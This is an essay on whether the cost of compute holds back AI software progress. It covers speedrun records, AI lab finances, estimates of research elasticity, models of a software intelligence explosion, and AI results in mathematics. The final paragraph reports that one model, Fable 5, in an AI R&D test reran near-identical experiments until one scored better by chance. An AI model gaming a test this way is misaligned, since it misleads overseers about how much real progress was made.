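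The NanoGPT speedrun shows what software can achieve when the hardware, data and goal stay the same. It is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, and those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

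That is more than sixfold a year, but the contestants were partly catching up, since most of the first 20 records came from applying published techniques that the starting program lacked. METR credits imported ideas with a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas with 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest with 1.6. One idea that originated in the contest was Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters, which developers have since used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

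Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations rather than running the chips harder. An earlier version of his group's paper gives almost the same rate, 1.58, for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. Both rates are only slightly faster than the recent 1.49-fold yearly gain in the performance per dollar of AI chips. At a small, fixed scale, software and hardware have therefore improved at similar rates, which is the pattern Hanson found so odd.

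The contest also provides a check on the finding that small refinements matter little. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain at this scale between 2019 and 2023. The speedrun's gains, if spread evenly over time, imply a 6.77-fold gain for the same years. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some real improvements, though contestants also found tricks that work only in the contest. The speedrun's gains were similar for larger models, if anything slightly smaller, so none of the winning ideas seems to share the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale.

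Research can be expensive even when the training budget is fixed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They ran about 10,000 experiments, used 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and cut the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. For the main contest, METR (July 2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

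### The compute it takes to invent a method

If Hanson was right that researchers need better machines to explore their ideas, important methods should have required a lot of compute to invent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He then estimated how much compute was used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

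Many of the methods needed surprisingly little compute to develop. A quarter needed a negligible amount, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Limiting each research team to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the methods, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips.

The transformer took little compute to invent. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, and all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at its theoretical speed could do in about 11 hours. The transformer is also the invention that benefited most from large computers, and getting most of that benefit took enormous hardware. Because researchers could still find it with modest hardware, it favors Hanson's variation over his original explanation.

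Bigger machines may still make good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. But Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at a small scale and then fail at a large one, which developers can discover only by paying for the larger test.

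Barnett's figures leave out most of those tests, along with failed experiments and everything companies kept secret. They include only the compute that researchers reported using, so the true amounts were higher. However, a team with less compute might also have got the same results with less.

The compute used to develop each new method grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding methods that needed a negligible amount, while compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more. But Barnett calculates that if the trend continues to 2028, a typical new method will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop, which few universities could afford.

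## Does the cost of hardware hold back AI software today?

The companies that build the leading AI models spend far more on machines than on people, so they are a good test of whether a large hardware bill holds software back. One of them, Anthropic, published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. It added third-quarter figures a week later.

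Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months, according to the research firm Sacra. That was 56 percent of its total operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Staff cost $1.7 billion, or about 10 percent (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Much of the rest was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

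Staff accounted for 15 percent of combined spending on people and machines, the same share as software in Boehm's chart for 1955. If the $1.7 billion for staff excludes stock awards, which the company's adjusted results suggest were worth about $1.1 billion, including them raises the share to 22 percent.

The prices behind that share have changed, though. The average Anthropic employee costs about $107,000 a month, or roughly $640 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. That is slightly more than General Dynamics paid per hour for its room-sized computer in 1955, before adjusting for inflation. Hardware dominated budgets then because each machine was so expensive, whereas it dominates Anthropic's budget because calculation is now cheap enough to be worth buying in enormous quantities. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its compute spending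 is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look similar. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Some of those payments may have been for things other than compute.

### Research, training and serving

An AI company uses compute to run experiments that look for better methods, to do the final training runs for the models it releases, and to serve those models to users. Serving brings in revenue and grows with the number of customers, so a company can spend more on it without taking money away from research.

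Epoch AI estimated how three companies divided their spending in 2025. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Research and development (R&D) compute includes experiments and final training runs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
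| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column rests on press reports from before the company published its accounts, but it has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute for the year. Anthropic has since reported $4.4 billion for the first nine months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned 67 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure in the fourth quarter. Revenue in that quarter was about $2.1 billion, so spending for the full year was roughly $7.4 billion.

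Much less is known about how companies divide R&D compute between experiments and final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute in 2024. At the same ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1 billion on experiments in 2025.

The same budget can therefore look dominated by hardware or by software. Compute took 70 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, similar to hardware's share in Boehm's figures for 1955. But much of that compute was used to develop software. Adding R&D compute to staff and other costs puts software development at up to 72 percent of spending, leaving out only the compute used to serve models. Boehm's categories made sense when programmers wrote a program at their desks and the machine only ran it, but they work badly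 when developers need the machine to find out whether a method is any good.

### Fast progress on a hardware-heavy budget

Devoting a large share of spending to hardware clearly doesn't prevent rapid progress in AI software, contrary to the budget argument. Compute took between 57 and 70 percent of spending at these three companies, yet by most estimates the compute needed for a given ability is falling by a factor of about 3 to 10 a year, faster than the price of calculation on AI chips.

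The cost of hardware could still slow progress, because nobody knows how fast AI software would have improved if chips had been cheaper. The share is also a poor measure of how much money researchers received. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic pays its staff $6.8 billion a year, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates it spent on staff and all other non-compute costs in 2025. Spending on hardware grew without reducing the payroll.

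Anthropic could also have hired more people without giving up any chips. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay its staff for more than 20 years. Good researchers seem to be scarcer than the money to pay them. Kabir mentions one who left Meta in September after a year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. When companies already bid that much, some of any extra money would go to higher pay for the same people. Employers in the 1960s similarly competed for the few programmers they considered exceptional.

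### What a 10 percent saving is worth

A large compute bill also gives a company a strong reason to improve its software. A method that cuts computation by 10 percent saves $1 billion for a company with a $10 billion bill and $1,000 for someone with a $10,000 bill. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $1 billion pays about 780 people for a year, while $1,000 pays one person for about an hour and a half.

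In general, work on efficiency pays for itself if

*share of the bill saved > cost of the work / size of the bill*

An Anthropic employee costs about $1.3 million a year, and the company's compute bill is running at almost $40 billion a year. A year of one employee's work pays for itself if it cuts that bill by about 0.003%. For the user with the $10,000 bill, eliminating all the computation would save only enough to pay for two days of the same employee's time.

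Total spending on compute matters less here than how many customers share it. A million users with $10,000 bills also spend $10 billion, and a 10 percent gain would save them the same $1 billion. But none of them would pay more than $1,000 for it, so whoever developed the method would have to sell it to many of them. Ready-made libraries like Intel's do this for common calculations. A single company with a $10 billion bill can keep the whole saving without finding any customers.

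The saving also depends on having a use for the computing power it frees. Tully reports that 70 percent of Anthropic's big infrastructure contracts by value cannot be cancelled, so the company has to pay for that capacity even if it stands idle. At present it can use everything it has. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5 billion of compute on short-term terms in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its long contracts. A 10 percent gain in efficiency would have let it buy less of this expensive capacity. But Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. If demand for its models fell short of the capacity it has committed to, better software would mostly leave more chips idle, and the incentive to improve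 it would shrink.

There is little sign so far that the cost of hardware is holding back AI software. Anthropic's spending on compute per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but its compute costs still quadrupled in a year. This ratio is a poor measure of efficiency, since it also depends on prices and on how much compute goes into research. Still, when a company's compute bill grows this quickly, each further percent of efficiency is worth more every year.

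### Who can afford an experiment?

Expensive experiments work against this incentive by limiting who can look for better methods. Suppose testing an idea costs $1 million and one idea in 50 cuts computation by 10 percent. Finding a good one then costs $50 million on average. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computation would save $1 billion a year. A company that spends $100 million a year would save only $10 million and would probably leave the search to others. If the method is useful for one year, the search pays only for companies that spend more than $500 million a year.

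Cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily make the search worthwhile for more companies. If the price of compute fell by 90 percent, a test would cost $100,000 and the search $5 million. Each company's compute bill would also fall by 90 percent if it kept doing the same amount of computation, so the search would be worthwhile for the same companies as before.

The change would matter much more to people who aren't trying to reduce their own bills. A university group with $200,000 can't afford one test at the higher price but can run two at the lower price. It will publish a good method even if it has little use for the savings itself.

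Such groups have been falling behind. On Barnett's figures, the cost of the compute used to develop a typical new method almost doubled every year. A grant that just covered this cost at first would cover less than a twentieth of it after five years. These groups can still develop some methods, since eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of those Barnett studied.

Large companies may run enough experiments to make up for the number that other researchers can't afford. With $1 billion, Anthropic could pay for 10,000 tests at $100,000 each. But a few companies then choose nearly all the ideas that anyone tries at scale, and they can all make the same mistake. Kaplan's scaling law, for example, went uncorrected for about two years, and a researcher who could afford only small models had little chance of noticing the error.

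### Can researchers replace compute?

Expensive hardware holds back AI software less if researchers can make up for a shortage of hardware. They might do this by choosing their experiments more carefully or by learning enough from small ones. But they might also reach a point where they can judge an idea only by paying for a big training run.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution, applied here to research compute and researchers. Above 1 the two are good substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, so more of one achieves less and less without more of the other. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of the two inputs, then

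*ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant*

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so progress depends on how many such experiments the company can run. They measure this number by dividing research compute by training compute, and they add training compute to the equation to allow for the growing size of an experiment. This time they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

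A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can lead to both answers. Over several years, wages stay the same and compute becomes 10 times cheaper. The lab's research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows 2.6-fold.

| | Compute as the input | Large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the input relative to wages | 10 times lower | 100 times higher |
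| Amount used per employee | 385 times more | 2.6 times less |
| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.2 |

In the first column, compute became cheaper and the lab used far more of it per employee, as it would if compute could easily replace people. In the second, a large experiment needed 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it cost 100 times as much. The lab still ran just as many experiments in total, as it would if experiments were indispensable.

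Neither result is very secure. The first relies on better data, but changing how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1. They describe this check as qualitatively similar to the main result, which is hard to accept because the main result puts σ well above 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives a σ of 1.49, with a wide margin of error.

The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but it has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on the press report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, apart from a constant. The estimate therefore comes from changes in headcount, wages and training compute, and can't show how companies adjusted their experiments. They warn that the estimate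 could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose a lab gets 10 times as many researchers and no more compute. The standard formula behind these estimates combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort. If they start out equally important, effort grows as follows:

| σ | Where the value comes from | Growth in research effort |
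|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Compute as the input | 4.6 times |
| 0.89 | The same, with compute priced differently | 2.9 times |
| 0 | Large experiments as the input | none |

The same figures apply to a lab that gets 10 times as much compute but no more researchers. The first two values differ less in practice than the words "substitutes" and "complements" suggest, because extra researchers still help a great deal when the value is 0.89. A shortage of compute would stop researchers from making progress only if the value were close to zero. According to Epoch AI's summary, a November 2025 article by Anson Ho and Whitfill argues that the data are less reliable than most people realize and that settling the question will take experiments. As of October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still treated strong complementarity as a possibility and left its effects to future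 research.

Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research up to 2024, but an AI agent that does research needs compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for their experiments. If agents could do all of the work, a lab could get both inputs by buying compute. If the price of compute then fell to a tenth, the lab could run 10 times as many AI researchers and 10 times as many experiments of a given size for the same money, so research effort would grow tenfold even if σ were zero.

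If AI agents did the research, software progress would depend more on the price of hardware than it has so far. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. But if agents can do only part of the research, the people who do the rest become the bottleneck, and cheaper chips help less.

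## Is technological creativity itself growing exponentially?

AI agents that do research could change the pace of invention in every field, but people disagree about what that pace has been so far. Some think invention has been accelerating for thousands of years, while others think it peaked in the nineteenth century.

*Technological creativity* is the rate at which a society produces useful new techniques. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, made it central to his explanation of why some countries grew rich. His *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress* separates four sources of growth: more capital, more trade, a larger economy and more knowledge. Only the growth from more knowledge comes from creativity. A village that buys a second plow or starts selling wool to its neighbors gets richer without knowing anything new.

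Mokyr also distinguishes macroinventions, radical ideas with no clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that make an existing technique cheaper or better. The printing press was a macroinvention, and the centuries of improvements to type, ink and paper were microinventions. He credits microinventions with most of the gains in productivity, but thinks they run out without new macroinventions to improve.

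Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* describes uneven technological progress, with little new technology in the classical world, many inventions in medieval Europe, and slow progress between the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution, despite the Scientific Revolution. Mokyr also endorses Cardwell's law, the observation that no country stays highly creative for long, partly because people who profit from existing techniques resist new ones. The world as a whole could still have progressed smoothly if one society took over whenever another stagnated, but nothing in this history guarantees that.

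### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, thinks this growth is automatic. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he argues that each stage of evolution, in both living things and technology, uses the more capable methods of the previous stage to create the next. For example, people designed the first computers on paper, and then used those computers to design better ones.

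Kurzweil sees Moore's law as only one case of this. Calculation was getting cheaper before anyone made a chip, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology eventually stopped improving, and another took over, so he doesn't expect the end of Moore's law to end the trend. Kurzweil (2006) extended the claim to communications and biology, and said he could predict the cost of a MIPS in 2010 or of reading a unit of DNA in 2012.

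In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of progress was doubling about every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling exactly every ten years would bring about 14,800 years' worth in a century, so reaching his figure would require slightly faster acceleration. He thinks progress is faster than steady exponential growth because the yearly percentage of improvement itself rises.

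Critics such as Lanier thought software was an exception, and Kurzweil answered them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with the example of speech recognition. In 1985 a program that recognized 1,000 words cost $5,000. By 2000 one that recognized 100,000 words cost $50, so the number of words a dollar bought had doubled about every 13 months. Kurzweil conceded that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of hardware.

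The example is weak evidence of progress in software itself. Half of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, is a hundredfold fall in price, and the price of a copy depends mainly on how many copies the developer expects to sell. The vocabulary also grew a hundredfold, but processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become about 1,000 times faster over those 15 years. A program could have used the extra speed to search a larger vocabulary without a better method.

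His most famous evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks toward the present.

People who choose milestones remember the recent past in more detail, and this alone can produce the same line. Suppose important inventions have always appeared at the same rate, but the number per year that gets onto the list falls in proportion to their age. If *T* is the number of years ago and *k* is a constant, then

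*inventions listed per year = k / T*, so *average gap between them = T / k*

With *k* = 5, the gap is 2 years for inventions from a decade ago, 20 years for those from a century ago and 200 years for those from a millennium ago. These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, and a chart drawn in 1500 would have shown the same acceleration leading up to 1500. Kurzweil later combined 15 lists compiled by other people, so he can't have picked the milestones to suit his argument. But the lists could share the same bias, since their compilers all lived at about the same time.

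Progress may still have accelerated. Stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, and even a great deal of forgetting is unlikely to explain that. But we can't use the chart to measure how much faster invention has become in recent centuries.

Extrapolating the curve is risky too. An S-curve eventually levels off, but at first it looks almost exactly like an exponential. The matching exponential is only 11 percent higher when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its final height, and twice as high when it has reached half. Even exponential growth in computing may not bring exponential growth in anything else. A reader of Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) pointed out that growth in computing power need not have a proportional effect on the economy.

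### Counting inventions

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) counted thousands of milestones instead of choosing a few, and reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center, compared a model in which technology advances exponentially without limit with one in which it approaches an economic limit. The model with a limit fitted his data better. He found that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873, and estimated that technology had reached about 85 percent of its limit and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

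Reason's *Creative Accounting* describes an analysis that used a list of about 7,200 significant innovations since the end of the Dark Ages, along with US patents per person from 1790 to 1999. Patents per person peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and then recovered to 75 percent of the peak.

Dividing by population greatly affects Huebner's result. The United States had about 100 million people in 1915, when patents per person peaked, and 279 million in 1999. The rate per person had fallen to 75 percent of its peak by then, but the country was issuing about twice as many patents. Similarly, the world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could have fallen by half while the total more than doubled. The decline Huebner found is therefore evidence that the average person invents less, which is compatible with technology improving faster than ever.

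The list also draws the same objection as Kurzweil's milestones. One critic, quoted in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), called it arbitrary and said it had no basis as a measure of innovation. Historians may need decades to recognize which recent inventions were important, which would lower the count for recent years. Biased selection can therefore produce an apparent decline as easily as an apparent acceleration. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, preferred to track particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said only some of these had grown exponentially.

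Citations offer a way to measure how original a piece of work was without asking anyone's opinion. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, applied one such measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. If a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors should cite it and stop citing the sources it built on. If it only adds to older work, they should cite both. The measure, called the CD index, is

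*CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)*

*F* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the sources. With *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 2, the index is 0.4. It runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely displaces it.

Park and colleagues found that the average disruption index fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same while total publications grew enormously, which suggests that science was producing about as many radical ideas as before, but with far more papers for each one.

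The decline may be partly an error in the data. *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) examined papers for which the database recorded no sources. The database can't show later papers citing those missing sources, so *B* and *R* are both zero and the index is exactly 1, however ordinary the paper. Missing source lists were more common among older papers, which raised the early averages. When Holst and colleagues left these papers out, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after allowing for the problem. Source lists have also grown longer over time, which makes a later paper more likely to cite one of the sources by chance and lowers the index.

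None of these counts shows a reliable trend in creativity, because each depends heavily on what its compilers recorded. Prices are better evidence, since they come from sales.

### Sixty-two falling prices

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. They used the early part of each record to predict the later part, and compared how well several formulas did. Two of them matter most here:

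*Moore-like: cost = A × e^(−mt)*

*Experience curve: cost = B × x^(−w)*

Under the Moore-like formula, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, at a rate that differs between technologies. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law predicted best, but the Moore-like formula came close.

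The two are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too. If total production is *x₀ × e^(gt)*, the experience curve becomes

*cost = B × x₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)*

This is the Moore-like formula with *m = w × g*. Suppose cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of total production. Cost then falls about 11 percent a year if production doubles every two years, but only about 2 percent a year if it doubles every ten, though the makers learn just as much from each unit.

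Many technologies therefore have something like a Moore's law, but at very different speeds, and probably only as long as production keeps growing. The evidence also has a selection bias, because people keep long price records mainly for products that succeed. The experience curve is also hard to apply to software. Making a million copies of a program takes no more experience than making one, so it isn't clear what *x* should count.

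### Eighteen times as many researchers

A steady fall in price can also hide a growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

*growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers*

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" applies this reasoning to Moore's law, using a growth rate of 35 percent a year in continuous terms, equivalent to a doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers. Maintaining this growth took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level,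 or by about 7 percent a year.

Companies kept transistor counts growing at a steady rate by hiring more researchers as better chips became harder to invent. A chart of transistor counts alone doesn't show this. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. They calculated that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

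The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million-fold, so the number each researcher added in a year rose about 165,000-fold. For users, the percentage is usually more meaningful, because someone with a billion transistors hardly notices another thousand. But "ideas are getting harder to find" then means that each further doubling takes more work, which is less surprising.

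Exponential progress in a technology is weak evidence of exponential growth in creativity. Chips could have improved exponentially because researchers became more creative, because there were more of them, or because they bought better equipment. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the exponential improvement required a growing number of researchers.

### When software improves software

The number of human researchers can't double every year for long. AI may change this, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of each improvement.

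Economists describe this race with a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, and twice as many researchers are available to supply it, so it takes the same amount of time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

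In symbols, let *A* be the efficiency of the software, *S* the research effort and *θ* a constant:

*growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−1/r)*

The last factor is growing difficulty. If *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A^(1 − 1/r)*, and each doubling takes *2^(1/r − 1)* times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

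| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 12 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 3.5 weeks |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a midpoint of 1.2. It also assumes that software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of recent progress, because effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year.

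Falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of chip researchers doubled about 4.2 times while the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times, or about five transistor doublings for each doubling of researchers (*r* ≈ 5). If chips could have designed and built their successors without help, progress would have accelerated even though research productivity fell every year.

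For AI software, *r* is hard to estimate because researchers and their compute have grown together. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold. If the researchers account for all the progress, *r* is ln 3 / ln 1.6, or about 2.3. If half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from their growing supply of compute for experiments, *r* is about 1.2. It drops below 1 if compute accounts for more than 57 percent. The answer therefore depends largely on how strongly compute limits new methods, and Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too unreliable to settle it.

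Even a reliable estimate of *r* might not be enough. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects that the standard models allow any number of researchers to work usefully at the same time. He points out that a second factory doubles output, but a second research team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

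Some steps also have to wait for others. A project that needs five successive rounds of week-long experiments takes five weeks, whether it has ten researchers or ten million. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten each one unless the chips are also faster. A million AI researchers also need some way to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

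Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets more researchers work on a problem at once, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Progress depends on the number of researchers or the number the technology can use, whichever is smaller. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but by less. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate to a new constant level.

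A hypothetical lab shows why past data can miss this limit. The lab has 10,000 AI researchers and tools that could coordinate 100,000. The number of researchers grows tenfold a year, while the number its tools can coordinate doubles. After one year all 100,000 researchers are still useful, so data from that year would not reveal the limit. After two years the lab has a million researchers and can use 400,000. After three it can use only 8 percent of them, and from then on its useful research effort doubles each year instead of growing tenfold.

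Trammell grants that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and logs without years of training. But he expects this to bring a single large jump rather than remove the limit. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and notes that individual AI researchers may become more capable as well as more numerous.

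His argument is a convincing reason to doubt existing forecasts, but it doesn't provide a new forecast, because nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time, to find the point where adding agents stops helping.

### What AI invented in 2026

The most dramatic evidence of AI creativity so far comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of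 Anthropic proved on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about 0.35 of every 100 problems should be settled in six months. The actual number was 32, roughly 90 times as high. The ratio is approximate because the two lists of problems differ, but no plausible correction would make 32 a normal result.

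OpenAI's October release shows how cheap such results have become. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63 percent of these and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary paid-chatbot computing, which Leech et al. put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the company spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

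Only 21 percent of the 372 results were counterexamples, which suggests that AI's strength is not mainly in searching for them, a task that takes patience more than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

It is less clear how original the proofs are. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his own tricks in them. The trick replaces a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two problems that he thought could hardly have been further apart. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians also rely on a few tricks that they apply again and again. A definition of invention that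 excludes reusing a known idea in an unexpected place would also exclude a good deal of human mathematics.

These results still fall short of technological creativity in Mokyr's sense, which requires useful techniques. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he was sure that people who understood the new ideas would find some. The burst can't continue at this rate for long. If 32 of the top 100 problems are solved every six months, the remaining 68 will be solved in little more than a year, and the hardest will presumably be left until last. To keep up the pace, mathematicians or AI systems would have to pose good new problems as quickly as they solve old ones.

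AI research is a harder test because nobody states the problem in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method for language models that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the original method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the original method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 made no real gain and repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short, so carrying out the idea was also difficult.

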